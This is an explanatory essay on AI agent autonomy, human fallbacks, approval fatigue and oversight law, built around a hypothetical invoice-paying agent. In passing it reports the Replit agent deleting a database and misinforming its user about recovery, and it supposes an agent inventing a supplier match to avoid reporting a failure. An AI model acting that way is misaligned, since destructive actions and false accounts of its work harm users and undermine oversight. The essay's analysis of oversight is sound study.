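The value of a fresh copy's review also depends on what the copy receives. If it sees only "Find the order, compare the totals and pay", it has nothing to object to. If it also gets the invoice and order 7731, it can notice that the suppliers' names differ. The company could instead hide the agent's answer and ask the fresh copy to find the order itself. This second vote could catch a random slip, but not a wrong guess that both copies make.

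## Is an agent with a human fallback still autonomous?

Even with all these checks, the invoice company needs a person, if only to sort out the payments that the checks stop. Whether the company can still call its agent autonomous depends on whether it takes the word to mean acting without step-by-step instructions, finishing work without help, or handling its own failures.

The invoice agent acts without step-by-step instructions, since nobody tells it which search to run next, and it finishes most invoices without help. But when it pays against order 7731, it doesn't detect the mistake, and someone else has to recover the money. The Replit agent was a more extreme case, since it also gave Lemkin the wrong answer about whether its deletion could be undone.

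Finishing without help is also different from handling failures well. If the agent finds no matching order, holds the payment and reports the problem, it has handled the failure well, even though the invoice stays unpaid until the clerk deals with it. If the agent invents a match, it finishes without help but makes things worse. A company that measured autonomy by the share of invoices completed without the clerk would reward the agent for inventing a match.

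### Who takes over when a car fails?

A car-industry standard treats the fallback as a separate question. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering organisation SAE and usually called J3016, defines levels of driving automation by the roles of the person and the system. An early SAE summary table, *Automated driving*, already had a separate column for who performs the fallback.

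At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions but may signal a person to take over, so someone has to be ready. At level 4, the system must perform the fallback itself by reaching a "minimal risk condition". The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes this as a state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't complete its trip. A typical example is stopping on the shoulder.

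A level 3 car can sometimes do this too. But Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, points out that the failure might happen on a bridge with no shoulder. A car that can't guarantee a safe stop under all the conditions it was designed for remains at level 3.

A level 4 car therefore doesn't have to finish every trip, but it has to stay safe when nobody comes to help. Holding a payment is the invoice agent's equivalent of pulling onto the shoulder. If the software holds every invoice the agent can't match, and the clerk can deal with them when she gets back from holiday, the arrangement resembles level 4. If she has to respond within minutes to prevent a wrong payment, it is closer to level 3. An agent halfway through moving a database may have no safe place to stop, like the car on the bridge.

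The comparison doesn't hold when the agent fails without detecting it. An agent that has invented a match carries on as usual, so neither the software nor the clerk starts a fallback. Because it misses such errors, the agent would fall short of level 4 even if the clerk didn't exist. Having someone to ask about the errors it does detect does not make it less autonomous in SAE's sense.

SAE also assigns roles according to a system's design, regardless of what people do. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Similarly, a clerk who approves payments without reading them still has the role of approver. Such levels show who is supposed to deal with a failure, but a company needs tests to find out whether that person does.

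### Remote help for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have nobody ready to take the wheel, but people still help them from a distance. An article by SAE (2021) gives the example of a vehicle that needs help with a passing manoeuvre. Under the revised standard, the vehicle is at level 3 if a person drives it remotely, and at level 4 if the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre on its own.

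Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, relies on the second kind of help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote staff answer specific requests from a car's driving system rather than monitoring the cars continuously, and the system can use or reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports one exception, a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents and could move a stopped vehicle.

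The self-driving truck company Aurora described a similar system in a letter to US senator Edward Markey, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Under Aurora's intended design, a truck that gets no answer to its request should still make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Level 4 requires this, but the letter gives no test results.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 revealed a weakness of this arrangement. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some of the delays added to the congestion.

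Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service sooner. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Remote assistants who treat each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, since they might have to move the cars in a particular order.

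A stop that is safe for one car can therefore cause trouble when hundreds of cars stop at once. The invoice company could have this problem if its order database went down. Every agent would hold its payments and ask the clerk for help at the same moment, and a staff large enough for an ordinary day would be far too small.

Remote help can also introduce errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. Waymo had told the senator that its driving system can reject suggestions, but in this case it evidently didn't. The car was driving itself throughout, but its mistake began with a person, much as the clerk can spoil a payment that the agent had right.

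### Grading agents by the user's role

Several researchers have proposed similar levels for software agents. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as something developers can choose separately from the agent's capability. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

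Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user. The invoice agent could work at any of them:

| Level | User's role | What the clerk would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Match each invoice herself, using the agent for individual searches |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the invoices with the agent and take over its work when she wants |
| 3 | Consultant | Give advice and preferences while the agent plans and does the work |
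| 4 | Approver | Approve consequential payments and help when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Read the activity log and switch the agent off in an emergency |

The agent described so far, which decides on ordinary invoices and stops for large payments or missing orders, is at level 4. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for work with many low-stakes decisions. They leave open how designers can prevent users from approving actions without thinking.

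Level 4 covers a wide range of workloads. The clerk is an approver whether she signs off on one payment a week or 200 a day. The company would probably describe these as very different degrees of autonomy, so it should report the number of approvals as well as the level.

A higher level also doesn't mean that the agent handles failures better. A level 5 agent that gets stuck has no way to ask for help, so it keeps trying or finds a way around the problem. An agent that invents a supplier's former name whenever it finds no order would fit this description. SAE's level 4 requires a safe outcome when something goes wrong, whereas level 5 on this scale requires only that no person takes part.

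Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since errors can build up with nobody to intervene. But they see a case for it in a closed environment where mistakes can't affect the outside world, or where developers can show that users make the result worse, for example because the information is too complex for them to understand. The clerk is in this second situation once the model outperforms her.

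They also suggest a way to measure how much help an agent needs. Evaluators first run it alone on a set of tasks, then allow more help in each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. Comparing the result with the level the agent was designed for could show whether it gets enough supervision. If the invoice agent is designed for level 4 but reaches an acceptable error rate only with level 2 help, the company is supervising it too little.

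Another proposal is for an independent body to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a new tool or moving the agent to a new environment. But a level 4 certificate might add little protection. Feng and colleagues themselves note that an agent that can do something risky after one simple approval is about as risky as an agent that needs no approval. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that an agent could easily get that approval.

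*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses the five levels to help companies classify the risks of their agents, with stricter controls at higher levels. It traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and benchmarks, notes that these scales often include fully autonomous agents, although none are yet in operation. That claim depends heavily on the definition of "fully autonomous", and another well-known paper uses the term quite differently.

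### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade agents by how much control the model has over the program. At the lowest level, the model produces text that does not affect what the program does next. At the second level it chooses between paths in the program, at the third it picks tools, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. They call an agent fully autonomous only at the highest level, where the model writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set.

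On this scale, the invoice agent is one step below the top because it can use only the tools the company has given it. It would stay there even if the company dismissed the clerk. An agent that could write and run any code would be at the top even if it sometimes asked for advice. The scale measures what an agent can do, which affects how large a failure can get, but not who deals with the failure.

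Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and earlier research for benefits and risks related to values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control. An inaccurate model that only routes requests may choose the wrong tool, while in a multi-step agent one error can lead to others. Developers who decide which code an agent can use can also block it from communicating with outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code could open security holes they never foresaw.

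Mitchell and colleagues also find benefits that grow with autonomy, including efficiency and help for people with disabilities, but "no clear benefit" from the final step to full autonomy. Supporters of full autonomy hope that it could offset human error or help with problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even an artificial general intelligence should leave people some control.

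Their analysis reviews and sorts claims but does not measure how much harm agents cause at each level, so it is better evidence of what kinds of risk exist than of how large they are. In their historical example, computers falsely indicated in 1980 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example applies less well to a clerk who sees only the agent's own report that the order matches and has no independent evidence to check.

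Still, their main recommendation doesn't require a person with better judgment than the model. Limits on an agent's code and tools work much like the separate databases Replit introduced. A company can accept the argument for such limits and still be sceptical about asking a clerk to approve every step.

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that developers should build systems in which people and agents work together before pursuing autonomy, and should measure progress by how well agents work with people. Their reasons are that agents hallucinate, misread vague instructions and cannot be held legally accountable for harm. A person can correct false output, clarify the instructions and take responsibility.

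The evidence for these benefits is uneven. The benchmark by Trinh and colleagues provides strong evidence that clarification helps, but people are much less reliable at correcting hallucinations. Making the clerk responsible may be simpler for everyone else, but it seems unfair if she had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

Zou and colleagues recognise some of these problems. They write that evaluations often ignore the burden on people, including the time they spend on feedback. They also write that experiments often use language models in place of people, although the models don't reproduce how much real people vary. A fair comparison with an autonomous agent would have to count the clerk's hours as a cost.

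The paper also shows how loosely people use the word "autonomous". It defines an autonomous agent as one that completes tasks "without human intervention", but its first example, GitHub Copilot, doesn't meet that definition, because the paper describes it as working with "minimal developer input".

### Do required approvals add safety?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that rules requiring approval of every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommends asking instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

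The argument draws on how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

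Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but an interruption rate doesn't show how many errors people catch. Only 32% of the interruptions were to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because users wanted to do the next step themselves.

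The comparison between beginners and experienced users has other limits. People who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start than those who gave up early, and they may attempt harder tasks. The default setting at the time required approvals, and some users may have taken a while to change it. Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to test. An accounts clerk watching the agent pay against order 7731 would have no equivalent of a failed test to prompt her to interrupt.

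The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches, while 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Whether a question is worth asking depends on the risk and the effort of answering, which these counts don't measure.

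Among other companies' agents that use Claude through Anthropic's API, human involvement is common but falls as tasks get harder. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Overall, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower. But people may also have reviewed results later, which Anthropic could not observe.

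Anthropic has a commercial interest in avoiding mandatory approvals, but its later experiment with dangerous commands supports the claim that frequent approvals provide little protection. Neither study tested whether people who monitor and interrupt catch more errors than people who approve each action, so the case against requiring approval for every action is currently stronger than the case for relying on interruptions. The case against requiring approval is weaker for the few irreversible actions, where an interruption would come too late.

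Anthropic's broader point in the study is that an agent's autonomy depends on the product and how people use it, as well as on the model. The same invoice agent could therefore be more autonomous on Friday afternoon, when the clerk approves everything, than on Monday morning. This conflicts with Feng and colleagues' definition, which would give the agent the same level of autonomy on both days because its design hasn't changed.

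### Does the label hide human labour?

Calling a system autonomous can make it easy to overlook the people who keep it running. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes "a small army of human overseers" behind self-driving vehicles. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles. All seven refused to give a figure, and the office accuses them of hiding the vehicles' "true level of autonomy".

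Waymo's published figures put an upper limit on how much help its cars get from remote staff. In February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one person for about 43 cars. The cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people working around the clock put in 11,760 hours a week, which comes to less than two minutes per ride, even if they were never idle. They couldn't have been driving the cars by remote control most of the time. They could still have answered a short question on nearly every ride, but the figures don't show whether they did.

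The companies could reply that people call employees autonomous even when they have supervisors. Interiano makes a similar argument for Aurora's trucks, comparing the remote staff's advice to the advice dispatchers already give human drivers. People don't say that those dispatchers drive the trucks. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, but only because those dispatchers monitor a flight throughout, and its remote staff don't monitor cars that way.

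This reply is right that receiving help doesn't end autonomy. The invoice clerk presumably asks a manager about unusual cases, and the company still trusts her to work independently. But it would not consider a trainee independent if he had to ask about every other invoice. An experienced employee also usually knows when she needs help and remembers the manager's answer next time, while agents often do neither.

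The two sides also mean different things by autonomy. The companies mean that the system does the driving and can stop safely if nobody answers. The senator's office is asking how often the vehicles finish a trip without help. A car that reliably stops safely but often needs help to finish a trip would still count as "level 4".

The kind of help matters too. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, which is remote driving in SAE's terms. Counting such a session together with an answer to a question about a closed road would be misleading, because the session replaces the system's driving while the answer only informs it.

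An invoice company could avoid most of this confusion by publishing a few numbers with the label. For every 1,000 invoices, it could report how many the agent asked about, how many of its decisions the clerk changed, and how much time she spent. It should also explain what the agent does when she isn't available. If she merely confirms the agent's decisions, that also matters legally, because some rules apply only to decisions made solely by machine.

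Changes in the ratio of remote staff to cars would be especially informative. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 remote staff on duty. If Waymo managed with far fewer, without longer waits or more incidents, that would be good evidence that its cars needed less help than before.

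## What does the law ask of the human, and who is liable when the fallback fails?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of certain systems to make those systems open to human oversight, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individuals made without real human involvement. Neither law has much to do with supplier invoices. The AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, which don't include paying a packaging supplier.

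Suppose the company also sells to individuals and uses the same agent to decide who may buy on credit. The AI Act treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. The clerk oversees these decisions. As in the earlier example, the model is right 95% of the time and the clerk 80%.

### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 of the Act, reproduced in full in the European Commission's *Article 14*, sets the oversight rules. They mainly bind the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use, either by building in safeguards or by identifying measures for the company that uses it to take.

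The clerk must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. A provider that tells her only that the agent is right 95% of the time hasn't helped her with any particular application. It would be more useful to know that the agent does badly on, say, people who have recently moved from abroad. She must also be able to interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of repayment.

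The provider must also enable her to "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider might try to meet this duty with an on-screen warning, but that might make her aware of the bias without changing many of her decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

Under Article 14, she must be able to ignore or reverse the system's output in any situation, or not use the system at all. But the article doesn't specify when she should use these powers or hold back, even though accuracy would fall from 95% to 80% if she overrode the agent every time she disagreed.

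She must also be able to stop the system "in a safe state", with a button or something similar. That is easy for credit decisions because applications can wait. An agent halfway through moving a database may have no safe state unless the provider has designed one, so this could be the most demanding duty for agents. A stop button works even if the person pressing it has worse judgment than the model, but she still has to notice that something is wrong.

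Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, context and "level of autonomy", but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exemptions for policing and border control.

Under the Act, human oversight is meant to deal particularly with risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as risk management, data governance and accuracy (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). If testing has already removed the obvious errors, the clerk is left with the ones hardest to see. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of them she must catch for the oversight to count as effective.

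The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include the credit agent, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

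According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards on how providers can comply. Those standards could require evidence that oversight works, such as a count of how many planted errors the overseers find. Companies must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems.

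### When is a decision "solely automated"?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

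Is a decision still solely automated if a bank employee signs it off? The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

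The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, the scoring was unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. If the court had ruled differently, perhaps neither company would have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

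The ruling depended on how lenders used the score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on the German court's finding that a low score almost always led to refusal. The same score could have a different legal status at a bank that often lent to people with low scores.

The judgment doesn't specify how much work the bank's employee would have to do for the decision to count as hers, and agreement rates can't show whether she did it. If a model is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 99% of the time, and someone who clicks "approve" without reading will agree 100% of the time. That gap will shrink as models improve. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, a regulator would have to look at what evidence they opened, how long they spent on it, and whether they caught planted errors.

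The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Since 5 February 2026, UK law has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the wider reform as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applied this definition to recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires a human who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed their hiring managers were making the decisions, but it found evidence that the software was often making them.

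In the ICO's example, software marks job candidates green, amber or red. The manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Those rejections count as solely automated even though she issued them. The same hiring process can therefore involve real human decisions for the candidates the software rates highest and none for those it rates lowest. The people who designed the scoring don't count as involved either, because they finished their work before anyone applied.

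The ICO's test requires competence but doesn't require the human to be more accurate than the software. The clerk could meet it by studying every credit application carefully before deciding and still make the results worse.

The ICO says employers can instead automate the decision and apply the legal safeguards, which include letting people contest the result and obtain human intervention. When the model is better than the reviewer, this may produce better decisions. Suppose the agent decides 100 credit applications and gets 95 right. Applicants contest four of the five wrong decisions and six of the right ones. The clerk reviews only these ten cases, of which the agent got six right. If she is still right 80% of the time, she gets eight right, and the total rises from 95 to 97.

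The complaints help by directing her to cases where the agent is likely to be wrong. The gain would disappear if contested cases were so difficult that she got only 60% of them right, and it would shrink if everyone who was refused credit complained. And few people will complain about credit they should never have received.

### California's rule on dismissals

California's rule is narrower and gives the human a more specific task. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026) bans some uses of automated systems outright, such as inferring an employee's race, religion or other protected status. It requires human review only of decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. A bill Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to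 National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the result using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. If the human can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the result. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the result.

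National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A human checks the employee's file and finds that the absences were protected leave. She doesn't need to read timecards better than the software, because the file contains a fact the software lacked. But the statute also appears to let her corroborate the result by rereading the same timecards, which would repeat the mistake.

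The Californian rule favours the employee when evidence is missing. Suppose a system recommends 100 dismissals and is right about 95. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the system's, would stop four of the five wrong dismissals but also 19 of the right ones. Errors would rise from five to 20, but in 19 of them an employee keeps a job they should have lost. Leaving aside its cost, the review is still worthwhile if wrongly dismissing someone is more than 4.75 times as bad as wrongly keeping someone, which legislators could reasonably believe.

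Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for such a decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts litigation over the phrase "primarily relies", which the statute doesn't define. An employer could argue that a manager made the decision and the software only informed it, much as SCHUFA argued that lenders made the decisions.

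### Guidance written for agents

These rules are mostly written for a system that produces one score or recommendation for a person to consider. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it produces anything that looks like a decision. If the credit agent searches for an applicant's history, picks a different person with the same name and writes a persuasive summary, the clerk may give the summary a meaningful review and still not learn of the mix-up.

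Regulators have begun to write about agents, but so far their advice is fairly general. In a January 2026 report, the ICO wrote that using agents does not remove "human, and therefore organisational, responsibility" for data processing, as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026). Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* describes the ICO's warnings that oversight becomes harder as agents gain autonomy in less predictable environments, and that leaving governance to end users won't always work, so suppliers may have to build in controls. The report does not prescribe detailed remedies, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026).

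Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, also from January 2026, is more specific about approvals. It tells organisations to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that people may trust an agent too much because it has been reliable in the past. In the same month, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how to secure agents.

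Asking for approval at a few chosen checkpoints fits the evidence on approval fatigue better than asking at every step. A checkpoint is easy to define, but a company has to test it to find out whether the reviewer catches errors. The credit agent's checkpoint should also show the clerk the records the agent used, because otherwise she can only judge how well it wrote the summary.

### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

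The legal scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to judge an algorithm's output reliably and correct its mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do. The policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency or vendor can answer criticism of an inaccurate algorithm by saying that a human always makes the final decision.

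Green proposes "institutional oversight." An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests this approach as a remedy for the AI Act's reliance on overseers who tend to take shortcuts.

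A private company can't hold a public vote on its credit agent, but it could adopt the requirement for evidence. It would measure how many wrong decisions the clerk finds and how many correct ones she wrongly overturns before telling anyone that she checks the decisions. With the error rates assumed here, the results would be a reason not to give her the final say on every application.

Defenders of oversight can reply that it serves other purposes besides accuracy. Someone who has been refused credit may want a person who can explain the decision, hear an objection and change the result. An applicant might say that the unpaid debt in the records belongs to someone else with the same name. The clerk can act on this even if the agent is better at assessing credit. As with the contested applications in the earlier calculation, her intervention could also improve the results overall.

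Some people also defend a right to a human decision on moral grounds. They believe that losing a job is serious enough that another person should have to take responsibility for it, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. An accuracy test can't refute this belief, because it is about how people should treat each other. Anyone who holds it should accept that it may make decisions less accurate.

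Both replies require the human to engage with the case. A manager who glances at a red score and clicks "reject" gives the candidate no explanation, no hearing and no real human decision. Green's criticism therefore seems stronger against routine approvals than against a right to reach someone who has the time and authority to reconsider.

### Who takes the blame?

A human fallback can also take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

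Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the plane. They made mistakes, but accounts that blame only pilot error omit how the automation had left them with little practice and a confusing situation, both problems Bainbridge described in 1983.

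The invoice clerk could easily end up in the same position. The company gives her 200 payments a day to approve, and one turns out to be wrong. The log shows her name and the time of her click, but not that the agent presented a false match as a fact or that she had about two minutes for each payment. The company's investigators may accept "the clerk approved it" as a complete explanation.

A Canadian case shows that outsiders who lose money are in a different position. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't allow applications after the trip, and it refused to pay.

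In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's defence, which was in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known which of the two to believe. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

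The decision doesn't bind other courts, and given its date, the chatbot probably wasn't a modern language model. But the reasoning extends to agents. If the invoice agent emails a supplier that a payment is on its way and the money doesn't arrive, the company will have trouble blaming the software.

Nobody at Air Canada had approved the chatbot's answer, so there was no employee to blame. If an employee had approved it, Moffatt would presumably still have had a claim against the airline, but the airline might have disciplined the employee. The case settles who is liable to the customer, but not how a company should treat its own staff when a fallback fails.

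California's SB 947 could give the clerk some protection. If her employer dismissed her primarily because software had ranked her as the least accurate approver, another person would have to corroborate the ranking. But that requirement wouldn't apply if a manager read the log himself and dismissed her for approving the payment against order 7731.

### A duty to override the better model

For ordinary supplier payments, the law requires very little of the clerk. The invoice agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals, so it wouldn't help a packaging company, although a freelancer whose invoice the agent refused to pay might rely on it. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the company using it still owes the right one €4,180 and has to recover the first payment itself.

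The company could impose its own duty on the clerk to override the agent whenever she believes it is wrong. At the accuracy rates assumed here, most of her overrides would be mistakes. The duty would make it clear who was responsible for each decision, but it would also produce more errors, and she would be responsible for nearly all of them.

A duty to defer would be no better. It would make her responsible for approving payments without giving her any way to prevent a bad one, and the company would lose whatever she knew about damaged deliveries and prices agreed by phone.

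The Californian rule suggests a more useful duty, to hold a payment when the evidence for it is missing. The clerk would look for the order number on the invoice, see that it wasn't 7731, and hold the payment until someone had phoned the packaging supplier. She wouldn't have to decide whether the agent was right about the supplier's former name. She can make this check reliably even if the model is much better than she is at matching invoices, provided the company gives her the invoice itself and enough time to read it.
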